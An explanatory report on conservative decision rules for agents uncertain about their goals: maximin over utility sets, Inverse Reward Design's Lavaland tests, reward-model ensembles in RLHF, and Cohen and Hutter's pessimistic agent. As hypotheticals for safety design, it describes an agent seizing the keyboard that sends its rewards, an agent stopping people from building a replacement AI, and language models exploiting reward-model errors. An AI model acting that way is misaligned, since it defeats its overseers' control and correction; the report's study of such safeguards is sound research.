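A policy is a plan for what to do after each possible observation, and X is the outcome. E is the expected value, given the facts O that the programmers supply about which universe the agent is in. The second condition shifts each function so that shutting down immediately scores zero. The best policy's lowest score therefore can't be negative, so the agent never chooses a policy worse than shutting down under any function in V.

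The facts in O matter because a plan can be harmless on average but do damage in our universe. Suppose two universes seem equally likely. In ours, a plan raises v₁ by 10 and lowers v₂ by 8, and in the other it does the reverse. Both functions rise by 1 on average, so an agent using maximin accepts the plan. If the facts in O show which universe is ours, the agent rejects the plan because v₂ falls by 8.

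This guarantee covers only the functions in V. Jessicata raised a similar concern about an earlier proposal, from Armstrong's *Creating a satisficer* (2015), in which one AI designs a limited successor without knowing which goal v must have its expected value left almost unchanged. If none of the possible goals resembled human values, Jessicata argued, the successor could destroy those values without changing the expected value of any v. For example, if the goals contained no mental concepts, it could lobotomise everyone. Armstrong answered that this would remove human opposition to an agent pursuing v, so it would still change v's expected value. His answer doesn't help the maximin proposal, which forbids lowering a function's value but encourages raising it.

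Designers therefore have a reason to make V large, but each function they add could control the agent's choice. In the extreme case, where V contains a function and its negative, the agent may be unable to do anything except shut down.

To give the agent a task, jessicata suggests adding a small multiple of a goal u to the lowest score. The agent may then push some functions' scores slightly below zero to achieve more of u. Jessicata warns that if the agent learns that u was wrong, it may try to raise the lowest scores when its makers want it to shut down.

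### Offsets and units

A utility function's zero and unit are normally arbitrary. Arbital's *Utility function* assigns a utility of 0 to having no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. An agent with these utilities prefers vanilla to a 50% chance of chocolate and otherwise nothing (worth 4), but prefers a 70% chance of chocolate (worth 5.6) to vanilla. Doubling all the utilities, or adding 5 to each, leaves these preferences unchanged. The only meaningful information in the numbers is the order of the options and that the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from nothing to vanilla.

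Maximin also requires the utility functions to share a unit and a zero, as the robot's ethical theories did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that treating one option as a special zero requires a further argument. The low-impact proposal has such an argument, since an agent meant to change little can reasonably measure gains and losses from what would happen without the agent. But this argument doesn't supply a common unit.

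One commenter on the post, from a group in Boston that called this the Ensemble Stability problem, worried that a function scoring far below the others would take the agent's attention and resources away from them. Jessicata replied that setting every function to zero at the status quo would mostly prevent this, but conceded that a function much harder to raise above zero would still draw more resources.

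Suppose an AI controls a dam. Function F measures the harvest on nearby farms, and function W measures the number of fish in the river. The AI can shut down, favour the farms, favour the river, or split the water between them. The last three options all waste less water than the current arrangement, so each raises both F and W. The table gives one set of values for F and three versions of W.

| Plan | F | W, offset by −100 | W, zero at status quo | W, zero at status quo and one tenth the size |
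|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Favour farms | 6 | −99 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Split water | 4 | −96 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Favour river | 1 | −94 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Maximin picks | | river | split | river |

With the offset, W is the lower score for every plan, so F has no influence. Removing the offset makes the split best, with a lowest score of 4. Dividing W by ten makes favouring the river best again, as it would be under W alone, because its lowest score is now 0.6 and the split's is 0.4.

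The last column could describe fish that are hard to help, or the original fish counted in tens. The numbers are the same, so maximin picks the same plan in both cases. Units don't affect the safety guarantee, because multiplying a function by a positive number never turns a gain into a loss. They affect only which of the acceptable plans the agent picks. When utility is measured from the status quo, a bizarre function in V can't make the agent choose a plan that scores worse than shutting down on any other function in V, but it can prevent nearly all the gains that were possible on the others.

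A designer could put the functions on a common scale by dividing each one by the largest gain possible under it, much as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does in bargaining theory. The split would then score two thirds under both functions, whatever the unit for fish. But this ignores how much is at stake under each function, as rescaling the ethical theories did. In the corridor, the agent would spend half its time on the bizarre reading, however little it could gain under that reading.

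The commenter also worried about what happens if V contains a mistaken function. If the agent predicts that people will notice the mistake and build a new AI without that function, it has a reason to stop them. Jessicata answered that the status quo already includes people building that AI. Stopping them would score below zero on the new AI's goal, so the agent wouldn't do it, provided that goal is in V. This is another reason to make V large.

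### Using evidence without weights

Jessicata also shows how the agent could learn which function is right without giving any function a weight. Suppose the right function is either v₁ or v₂, and the agent sees a signal, either o₁ or o₂, before it brings about one of three outcomes. The signal is o₁ with probability 0.75 if v₁ is right, and o₂ with probability 0.75 if v₂ is right.

| Outcome | v₁ | v₂ |
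|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 5 |
| x₃ | 3 | 3 |

Without a signal, a maximin agent picks the compromise x₃, which scores 3 under both functions. With a signal, it can choose x₁ after o₁ and x₂ after o₂. This policy scores 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 on average if v₁ is right, and the same if v₂ is right. That is more than 3, so the agent follows the signal. It would do so whenever the signal is right more than 60% of the time. The calculation uses the probability of each signal if a given function is right, but not the probability that the function is right.

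If makers who meant something bizarre would behave differently, the agent could keep the bizarre function in its set and plan to serve it only after seeing that behaviour. This plan can fail under maximin when the bizarre function is hard to raise. Suppose v₂ is divided by 100, so that x₂ scores 0.05 and x₃ scores 0.03. Following the signal now scores 3.75 under v₁ and 0.0375 under v₂. Choosing x₃ instead of x₁ after o₁ raises the score under v₂ to 0.045, so it ranks higher under maximin, although the score under v₁ falls to 2.25.

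If the agent can also choose at random, its score under v₁ falls even further, to about 0.05, because it picks x₂ about 98% of the time after o₁, the signal that favours v₁. Making the signal 99% reliable hardly changes this. The agent still gives up a lot under v₁ for a tiny gain in the rare case where v₂ is right and the signal is wrong.

The facts in O can also stop the agent from using the signal. Jessicata wants O to include as much as possible of what people already know, because the safety guarantee holds only relative to O. But suppose the signal is a person's answer to a question, and O describes the person well enough to predict it. The probability of o₁ is then some number p whether v₁ or v₂ is right. Following the signal scores 5p under v₁ and 5(1 − p) under v₂, and the lower of these is at most 2.5, so the agent goes back to x₃. Jessicata saw no clear way to avoid this without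 weakening the guarantee.

O would be hard to supply in any case, because nobody can write down everything they remember. Even the zero point is hard to calculate, because the agent has to estimate what would happen without it, including how likely people are to build a friendly AI.

### A soft minimum and a sum of logarithms

One way to reduce a single function's control is to replace the minimum with a soft minimum, which gives low scores extra influence without ignoring the rest. Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* suggests one in place of an expected value over many possible goals, which edge cases could dominate. A commenter on jessicata's post also wondered whether it might help. A standard formula is

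soft minimum = −t · log(average of exp(−v/t) over the functions in V).

When t is very small, the soft minimum is close to the ordinary minimum, and when t is very large, it is close to the average. In the dam example with the shrunken W, the agent favours the river at t = 0.1, splits the water at t = 1 and favours the farms at t = 10. A soft minimum can therefore stop a hard-to-raise function from controlling the agent's choice, but only if the designer picks a suitable t. If t is too large, the agent will neglect a sensible function that someone happened to write in small units.

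A weaker safety guarantee remains. Shutting down still scores zero, and with n functions in V, the chosen plan can't push any of them more than t·log n below zero, which is about 0.69 for two functions and t = 1. But the soft minimum still needs the baseline. If W keeps its offset of −100, the agent favours the river at t = 1, just as it does under maximin.

The Boston commenter had suggested a rule that starts out close to linear and approaches maximin as the AI's resources grow. A soft minimum with a fixed t can behave this way. While the agent can move each function only slightly from zero, it acts almost as if maximising the average. As its resources grow and the gaps between the scores become much larger than t, the lowest-scoring function largely determines its choices. The soft minimum therefore protects least against control by a single function when the AI is most powerful. With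 two functions, a gap of 5t already gives the lower one more than 99% of the influence over small changes.

The suggestion to use logarithms came from a discussion of goals that depend on outdated concepts. In *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, Jozdien (2024) imagines an eighteenth-century altruist who decides whether to eat meat by asking whether animals have souls. A helpful answer has to translate the altruist's goal, much as the diamond-maker has to translate its own. In the comments, one reader asks whether an AI could apply maximin across all reinterpretations of its target. Another proposes maximising log T₁ + … + log T_N instead, where each T is the score under one interpretation.

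With a sum of logarithms, multiplying a function by a constant adds the same amount to every plan's total, so units no longer matter. The agent splits the water whether W keeps its original scale or is divided by ten. The sum also goes up whenever one score improves and no other falls, which was the reader's reason for suggesting it. Under maximin, raising F from 4 to 5 while W stays at 0.4 makes no difference.

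But the logarithm falls without limit as a score approaches zero. If zero is the status quo, a plan that leaves one function unchanged counts as infinitely bad, however much it helps the others. Maximin also scores such a plan low, but still ranks it above any plan that makes a function worse. If no plan can raise a particular function above zero, the sum of logarithms can't rank the plans. Adding a small constant to each score before taking logarithms avoids this, but makes the ranking depend on the units again.

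Even when every score is positive, the rule gives each function equal influence, regardless of how plausible it is. In the corridor, the agent would again spend half its time on the bizarre reading. If there were nineteen bizarre readings, each favouring a different place, the agent would spend nineteen twentieths of its time on them. Multiplying each logarithm by a weight would make the time shares match the weights, but the rule would then need weights, as trimming does.

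The reader who suggested logarithms doubted the idea would matter much in practice, because uncertainty about the target could produce too many possible interpretations for an AI to score. Another reader replied that planning already involves exponentially many possible plans. Even if an AI could score every interpretation, a bizarre one with thousands of versions would have far more influence than a sensible one with a single version.

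## A robot that doubts its reward function: the Lavaland experiments

In the examples so far, someone had to write down the candidate set. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the robot works it out by treating the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about the one the designer intended.

In the Lavaland experiments, a designer called Alice wants her robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps that contain only dirt, grass and the target. Rob later encounters lava. The tests never checked the score her function gives lava, so that score is arbitrary, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight into the lava.

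### The written reward as evidence

Each reward function here is a list of coefficients w, one for each terrain feature. A route ξ has a list φ(ξ) of feature totals, such as the number of dirt squares it crosses. Its reward is w·φ(ξ), the sum of the totals, each multiplied by its coefficient.

The method assumes that Alice is fairly good at her job. If w* is the reward she intends, she is more likely to write a function w̃ the better the routes it produces on the training maps M̃, as judged by w*:

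P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w*·φ̃).

Here φ̃ is the average of the feature totals when Rob follows w̃ on the training maps, and β measures Alice's reliability. At β = 0 her choice carries no information. Bayes' rule then gives the weight of any reading w after Rob has seen what she wrote:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior, the weight Rob gives w before he sees Alice's function. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · w·φ) over all the functions she could have written, where φ stands for the average feature totals that each function would produce. Without Z(w), a reading that gave every route a huge reward would look well supported.

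No training map contains lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero whatever reward function Alice writes. The lava coefficient is therefore multiplied by zero in the numerator's exponential and in every term of Z(w). Two readings that differ only in that coefficient fit the evidence equally well and keep the relative weights they had in the prior. If the prior makes +10 and −10 equally likely, Rob still can't tell whether lava is good or bad, even if Alice's function gives it a definite score.

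Computing Z(w) exactly would require planning routes for every reward function Alice might have written, so the paper approximates it in two ways. Sample-Z sums over a random sample of reward functions plus the candidate. (The printed formula omits the exponential in the candidate's own term.) MaxEnt-Z sums over routes instead, which amounts to pretending that Alice demonstrated β routes with average features φ̃ and inferring her reward from those demonstrations.

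### Four versions of Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They ran four versions of the task and measured the fraction of test runs in which the robot entered lava.

| Version | What the robot observes | How lava can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
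| Side effects | One indicator for each terrain, including lava | No training map tested the lava coefficient |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with indicators for grass, dirt and target | One sensor registers lava as grass, the other as target |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per square, with a different distribution for each terrain | A reward fitted to the other three terrains gives lava an arbitrary score |
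| Classifier features | The output of a classifier for the other three terrains | The classifier may label lava as target |

In the first two versions, the researchers drew the written reward at random. In the last two, they set it to 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. For the raw observations, they fitted a linear function to 1,000 sample squares. They compared a robot that followed the written reward literally with robots that used either shortcut to infer the intended reward and then planned for the worst case.

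The inferring robots avoided the lava in the side-effects version, and in the reward-hacking version they entered the deceptive squares less often than the literal robot. Results with raw observations were similar. Every robot did worse with the classifier, which labels each square separately and so had a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava square for the target. The classifier also made the inference harder, because its labels are not a linear function of the observations.

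These results show that the method can work when the designer's mistakes fit the model. No human designers took part, and the researchers left studies with them to future work. The literal robot neither inferred the reward nor planned for the worst case, so comparing against it doesn't separate the effects of the two.

### The worst case by route or by square

Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself make a robot cautious. If Rob maximises expected reward, he acts as if the average coefficients were certain, so he treats lava as harmless when its possible good and bad values balance out. In a small example from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot can reach its goal faster by crossing a square of unknown reward. When the robot scores routes by their average reward, crossing is worth 8.0 and going around 5.2. When it scores them by the average minus two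 standard deviations, crossing drops to 2.7 and the robot goes around.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied maximin to a sample of reward functions that the robot draws from the posterior (the functions' weights after the evidence). In one version, the robot scores each route by its lowest total reward under any sampled function. In the other, it finds the lowest reward for each square separately and adds these up along the route.

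The two versions can lead to different choices. Suppose a shortcut crosses one square of lava and one of ice, both unfamiliar, while a detour avoids both but reduces the reward by 2.

| | Lava | Ice | Whole shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled function 1 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Sampled function 2 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Lowest for each square | −10 | −10 | −20 |

If the robot compares the lowest total score for each route, the shortcut gets 0, which beats the detour's −2. If it instead takes the lowest score for each square and adds them up, the shortcut gets −20, so the robot goes around. Neither sampled function penalises both lava and ice, so this second choice depends on a third reading of the goal that combines the worst parts of the other two and was never in the candidate set.

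The square-by-square version was substantially more robust in the experiments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because the robot has only a limited sample of reward functions. The whole-route version needs a single sampled function that penalises every dangerous terrain, while the square-by-square version can rely on different functions for different terrains.

The difference is large with ten unfamiliar terrains. Suppose each has an independent 50% posterior probability of being harmful. The reading in which all ten are harmful then has a probability of 1 in 1,024, and a sample of 50 reward functions has only about a 5% chance of including it. But for each terrain, the sample almost certainly includes at least one function under which that terrain is harmful, so the square-by-square robot nearly always acts as though all ten were harmful. This protects it from lava, but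 the paper concedes that it would also keep the robot away from unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold.

### Where to put zero

Like the low-impact agent, the planner needs a baseline. Suppose two sampled functions give these rewards:

| Route | Function 1 | Function 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava shortcut | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Dirt detour | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Maximin chooses the shortcut, and both routes get their lowest score from function 1. Measuring scores relative to the detour gives the detour 0 under both functions and the shortcut 2 under function 1 and −5 under function 2. Function 2 then determines the choice, and the robot takes the detour. Measuring relative to the shortcut gives the detour −2 and 5, so the robot takes the shortcut again. Maximin chooses the baseline route unless another route scores higher under every sampled function.

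Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three baselines. The first gives the starting square a value of zero under every function, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. The second gives zero to the average features of the training routes, so the robot tends to look for similar routes. The third compares each route with the rewards available on all other routes under the same function. The second baseline did best, which the researchers attributed to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expected the right choice of baseline to depend on the situation.

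A fourth possibility is to judge each plan by its regret, the gap between its value and that of the best plan available under the same reward function. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes this approach for language models, on the grounds that worst-case value is not always the right benchmark. In the table above, the shortcut's largest regret is 5 and the detour's is 2, and adding a constant to either column changes neither figure.

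Minimising the worst regret would also change the result in the corridor example, where maximin had the agent spend ten elevenths of its time on a bizarre reading that offered only 0.1. If the agent spends a share q of its time at the right end, its regret is 1 − q under the sensible reading and 0.1q under the bizarre one. The larger of these is smallest at q = 10/11, so the agent spends only one eleventh of its time on the bizarre reading. If that reading offered 10 instead of 0.1, its share would return to ten elevenths. Unlike maximin, this rule gives a reading more influence when more is at stake under it, but neither rule depends on how likely the readings are.

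### Sampling as an unstated form of pruning

Maximin ignores weights, but Rob applies it only to the functions in his sample, and functions with more weight are more likely to be sampled. Sampling therefore tends to leave out low-weight functions, even though no threshold has been stated. A function with weight p appears in a sample of N independent draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The figures in this part are this report's own calculations.

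| Sample size | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.001 | Weight 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | almost 1 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | almost 1 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

A sample of N functions thus works roughly like a plausibility threshold of 1/N, except that chance determines whether a reading near the threshold is included. With 1,000 draws, two identical robots could act differently because only one happened to draw the bizarre reading. If a designer uses more computing power to draw a larger sample, it will approximate the posterior better but also include more bizarre readings, so the robot may become more cautious even though it has learned nothing new about what Alice wants.

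The same thing happens when no single reading stands out. Suppose the lava coefficient follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The lowest value in a sample averages about −22 with 50 draws, −32 with 1,000 and −37 with 5,000. If going around the lava lowers the reward by 30, a robot that uses 50 draws will usually cross one square of lava, while one that uses 5,000 will almost always go around. Going around may well be the better choice, but the designer should make that choice knowingly instead of letting it depend on the number of samples.

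One alternative is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average reward, because both estimates stabilize as the sample grows. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, compared this with using each square's lowest reward across 10 or 100 sampled functions. Subtracting the variance once gave the best combination of high reward and low uncertainty. Subtracting 100 times the variance, or using the lowest of 100 rewards, kept the robot close to its starting point. Liampas calls this blindness to success, and warns that a very large penalty for variance could make a robot choose a harmful action because it was certain of the result.

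The variance penalty doesn't remove fanaticism either. A reading with weight 0.001 that scores a plan 10 points below all the others lowers the average by 0.01 and adds about 0.1 to the variance. At 100 points below, it lowers the average by 0.1 and adds about 10 to the variance. The penalty does take the reading's weight into account, but it grows with the square of the gap, so an extreme reading can control the choice at a smaller gap than it would under expected value.

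### Asking the designer

A robot could reduce its uncertainty by asking questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes Alice, who writes a reward function for a program that buys flights. She would pay $5 more to avoid a stop and $3 more to avoid flying overnight. Her first function counts only the price, so the program picks a $6 flight with a stop over a $7 nonstop flight. She adds a penalty for stops, sees the program pick the $7 flight, and considers the job done. Because she forgot to penalize overnight flights, the program later buys one.

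Her final function shows only that the $7 flight was best. The program can learn more by asking her to choose between two functions that both ignore stops, one of which picks a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but choosing the $8 one shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight. The program selects the question with the highest expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about her answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew her true reward. This favours questions whose answers are clear to Alice but hard for the program to predict.

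In tests with simulated designers, choosing from small sets gave better results in new environments than the original method after as few as five questions. The program planned with the average reward, not the worst case. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their questions can't reveal the coefficient of a feature that is absent from the training environment, as lava was.

Later versions change the environments as well. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) has the program propose new environments to the designer, again chosen for the information they should yield. Liampas instead collects environments that the robot meets in use and has the program ask the same question about each one. With batches of five environments, his program identified the true reward after six questions, or thirty answers. With a single environment, it needed about fifty questions to come close and never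 identified the reward completely. Once the answers had made the reward clear, the cautious planner gave up little reward for safety.

Asking the designer questions is a better way to narrow down the possible readings than sampling, because the answers come from someone who knows what the goal is for. Suppose each answer is nine times as likely under the sensible reading as under a bizarre one. Three answers then cut the bizarre reading's relative weight by a factor of 729. If that weight started at 0.001, even a sample of 5,000 readings would include the bizarre one less than 1% of the time. But questions can't separate two readings that imply the same answer to every question asked. The simulated designers in these experiments also answered from a reward function they already had, whereas real people may not know what they would want in a strange case until they encounter it.

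### Several reward models for one language model

Language-model developers face a similar problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model may exploit the reward model's mistakes. One defence is to train several reward models (an ensemble) and combine their scores. In 2024 Thomas Coste and colleagues compared using the average score, the minimum score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

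*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that with the minimum, the language model can't gain from some members' mistakes as long as one member does not overestimate the answer's quality. The paper adds that the minimum is so conservative that it can reduce performance.

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) arrive at the soft minimum, the rule from the low-impact proposals discussed earlier, as a way to combine the scores. In their example, eight of ten reward models rate a suspect answer highly and two flag it. They note that when t is small, the result is sensitive to any single low score.

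A single model can change which answer is chosen. Suppose nine models give an answer 1 and the tenth gives it −5, while all ten give a duller answer 0. The first answer has the higher average, 0.4 to 0, but the lower minimum, −5 to 0. Its soft minimum is about 0.2 at t = 10 and −2.7 at t = 1, so the choice under that rule depends on t. Subtracting twice the sample variance from its average gives −6.8, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues also point out this problem.

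Taking the minimum rejects a good answer if the tenth model is faulty, but rightly rejects a flawed one if that model is the only one to detect a real problem. We can't tell from the ten scores which has happened, and Hahami and colleagues report no experiments.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared the minimum with the average and found little difference. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems in school mathematics, and five reward models scored them. Choosing the answer with the highest minimum score gave a correct answer for 10.8% of the problems, and choosing by the average gave one for 10.0%, a difference of one problem. However, all five were ordinary reward models, so the test doesn't show what a bizarre one would do, and the language model solved only about 3% of the problems in a single attempt. Afrin and Shihab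 also prove that scores alone can't reveal an error shared by every model in an ensemble, so neither the minimum nor the average protects against such an error.

A low-weight member can also control the choice without benefiting from it. An earlier method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a separate reward model for each group of people and raises the score of the worst-off group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that the minority group's results get worse as its share of the data shrinks, and that the group needs a share of about 20% to come near parity with the majority. Maximin gives a small group's reward model the same influence as any other, but it can't make up for that model's lack of training data.

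*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) replaces the ensemble with a much larger candidate set, made up of every reward function that has a given correlation with the written one in the situations that a reference policy visits. These functions all have the same average and variance there, which gives them a common baseline and unit. In situations that the policy never visits, a function can assign any score, so the worst case is unlimited, as it was for lava. In an RLHF test, the method had a better worst case than an ensemble, but that worst case was the one the method was designed to improve.

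Liu and colleagues warn that a set this broad can make the agent too cautious, so they also try pruning it to rewards that are linear combinations of known features. The pruned version did best when the evaluation used rewards built from those features. When the evaluation added features missing in training, the pruned version's performance fell, while the unpruned version lost very little. The pruning had removed implausible rewards, but also some that the agent needed to guard against.

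## A pessimistic agent with an adjustable plausibility threshold

Rob ignored unlikely reward functions only because his sample was limited. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent whose designer sets the cut-off directly, with a number β between 0 and 1. Like AIXI, the agent is theoretical, and nobody could run it with a rich set of hypotheses. But Cohen and Hutter prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given disaster, even if its designer could not have described that disaster in advance.

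### Keeping the most probable models

The agent starts with a list of world-models and a weight for each. Each world-model predicts what the agent will observe and what reward, from 0 to 1, it will receive after any sequence of actions. The agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it gathers evidence. At every step it keeps models in descending order of weight until their total weight exceeds β. It then uses maximin, choosing the plan whose lowest expected reward under any kept model is highest, with later rewards counting for less.

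Suppose five models have weights of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1, 0.04 and 0.01.

| β | Models kept | Their total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 0.98 | 4 | 0.99 |
| 0.995 | 5 | 1 |

The fifth model has no influence at β = 0.98. Raising β to 0.995 means it can block any plan, although its weight is still only 0.01.

These candidates are world-models that include rewards, not translations of a goal. The agent's goal is always to get as much reward as possible. Because the agent observes the rewards it gets, it can have evidence for or against a candidate. Such evidence was hard to imagine for the question of whether carbon-14 "really" makes diamonds. The models also all predict the same reward signal, so their predictions share a unit and a zero without rescaling.

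Two world-models can still act like two readings of a goal. Cohen and Hutter imagine an operator in Oxford who types in the agent's rewards. On one model, the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and on another it depends on which keys someone presses. The two models agree for as long as the operators type in what they think. Suppose the keyboard model has a weight of 0.9 and the satisfaction model has 0.1, with these values:

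| Plan | Satisfaction model | Keyboard model | Expected value | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Seize the keyboard | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

An agent that maximises expected value seizes the keyboard. The pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 keeps both models and carries on working. With β = 0.85, it prunes the model that matches its makers' intent and keeps only the keyboard model, so it seizes the keyboard. Cohen and Hutter's version of this example has no numbers. They present it as informal motivation and say that it needs a more rigorous argument.

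### Handing control to a mentor

An agent this cautious might never try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who can choose an action on its behalf. The mentor could be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent has a second list of weighted hypotheses, called mentor-models, about how the mentor behaves. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their weights, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn if both were correct. It hands control to the mentor if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount.

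For example, suppose the mentor would earn 0.8, the agent's worst case is 0.5, and the random amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent then hands over to the mentor with 15% probability. It also hands over whenever all its plans have a worst case of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any β below 1, the agent's own policy does at least as well in the long run as the mentor's would from the same position, and that the probability of handing over falls to zero. They assume that the true world is on the list of world-models, that the mentor's real policy is on the list of mentor-models, and that the real reward never drops below some fixed positive amount. The first assumption is weaker than it sounds, since the list can include every world that a computer program could simulate.

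These results give no time limit, so the agent might need the mentor for a very long time before it does well alone. They also compare the agent with the mentor only "from the same position", so if the agent has already damaged the world, the comparison is with what the mentor could achieve in that damaged world.

### Why the agent doesn't cause the first disaster

The safety result is Theorem 11. Let E be an event, defined as a set of histories that end with an action, so that E happens when an action completes one of them. Let w(μ) be the starting weight of the true world-model, μ. Then the probability that the agent never causes E before the mentor does is at least

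1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)).

The number c_E is positive and depends on the event E. The theorem assumes that the list contains every world-model that a program can run within certain time and memory limits, and that the true model is one of these. A program must also be able to check at every step whether E has just happened without exceeding those limits.

The proof introduces a world-model called μ_E, which is identical to the true model μ until E happens and then predicts a reward of zero forever. μ_E is also on the list, because a program for it only has to run μ and keep checking for E. The number c_E is the starting weight of μ_E divided by that of μ.

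Until E happens, μ_E and the true model μ assign the same probability to everything the agent sees. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their weights by the same factor at every step before E, so the ratio between them stays at c_E however much evidence the agent gathers.

The models the agent drops always have a total weight below 1 − β, so it can't drop μ_E while μ_E has a weight above 1 − β. As long as μ_E stays in the set, any plan that starts by causing E has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore doesn't cause E itself. It picks a plan with a better worst case or, if there isn't one, hands over to the mentor.

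The argument could still fail if misleading evidence reduced the true model's weight, because the weight of μ_E would fall with it. Cohen and Hutter show that the true model's weight has at most a 1/c chance of ever falling to 1/c of its starting value. They compare this to a fair bet, where nobody can have more than a 1/c chance of multiplying their money by c.

Suppose w(μ) = 0.5 and c_E = 0.001, so that μ_E starts with a weight of 0.0005. For a 99% guarantee, μ_E has to stay in the set even if its weight falls by a factor of 100, to 0.000005. This requires a β of at least 0.999995. At β = 0.999, which sounds very cautious, the formula gives −1, which guarantees nothing.

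Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a while first could raise w(μ). That would help very little in this example, because w(μ) can at most double and the ratio c_E stays the same until E happens.

The guarantee works only because a model with very little support controls the agent's choice. Suppose causing E would bring a reward of 0.9 on every model except μ_E, and the best alternative would bring 0.8 on all of them. The expected value of causing E is about 0.8996, so an agent that maximises expected value causes it. The pessimistic agent refuses because of μ_E, which has only one two-thousandth of the total weight. This kind of control was a fault of maximin in the hallway and the corridor, but here it prevents the disaster.

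### What the guarantee leaves open

Theorem 11 only stops the agent from taking the last step towards E. An example from Cohen and Hutter shows why this matters, although they use it to make a different point. A mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 0.5. Whatever the value of β, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, so it does better than the mentor. An observer testing whether the choices are biased towards heads will eventually be 99% sure that they are.

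Let E be the event that the observer reaches 99%. If β is high enough, the agent probably won't make the choice that causes E. But E happens anyway, so the choice that causes it is probably one of the mentor's coin flips. The agent's preference for heads supplied the evidence, and the mentor happened to complete the event. Similarly, an agent could bring a real disaster close and then hand control to a mentor who can't prevent it.

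Cohen discusses this limit in an AI Alignment Forum post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen 2020). An action that will probably lead to E later is also an event, so the theorem could cover it directly. But recognising such an action may take far more computation than recognising E, so the corresponding strange model might not be on the list.

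### Harmless novelties have strange models too

The proof works whether or not E is bad, so every event that has not happened yet, and that a program can recognise quickly enough, has its own version of μ_E. Suppose a warehouse agent could vent a toxic coolant into a corridor where people work, or stack the boxes in a pyramid. If the models for these two events have the same weight, no value of β can be relied on to keep the coolant model and drop the pyramid model. The designer can have an agent that refuses to do either of these things before the mentor does, or an agent with no guarantee against venting the coolant.

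A lower β doesn't reliably remove the strange models either. Suppose the true model has a weight of 0.5, and a thousand strange models, each about a different untried event, share the other 0.5 equally. At β = 0.9, the agent keeps the true model and 801 of the strange ones. The paper allows ties to be broken in any way, so the 199 events the agent is free to cause are chosen arbitrarily. More evidence doesn't help, because each strange model keeps its weight relative to the true model until its event happens.

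The starting weights determine which events come first. Theorem 11 allows any weights above zero, but agents like AIXI normally use a simplicity prior, which halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. One can describe μ_E by describing μ, then E, and adding a short fixed instruction for combining them. The ratio c_E is therefore roughly 1/2 raised to the number of bits that E and the instruction add. The next table shows how far below 1 the designer can set β and still keep a 99% guarantee, again with w(μ) = 0.5.

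| Extra bits needed for E | c_E | Largest allowed 1 − β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in a thousand | about 5 in a million |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | about 5 in a billion |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | about 5 in a trillion |

These figures don't depend on how bad E would be. Cohen's post uses the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead". Recognising that event would take a long program, because the program would have to identify people and predict whether they will survive, while a short program could recognise "The agent has sent the same message three times". Since the agent keeps models in order of weight, at any β where it keeps the strange model for everyone's death, it also keeps the strange models for all the untried events with shorter descriptions, most of which are harmless.

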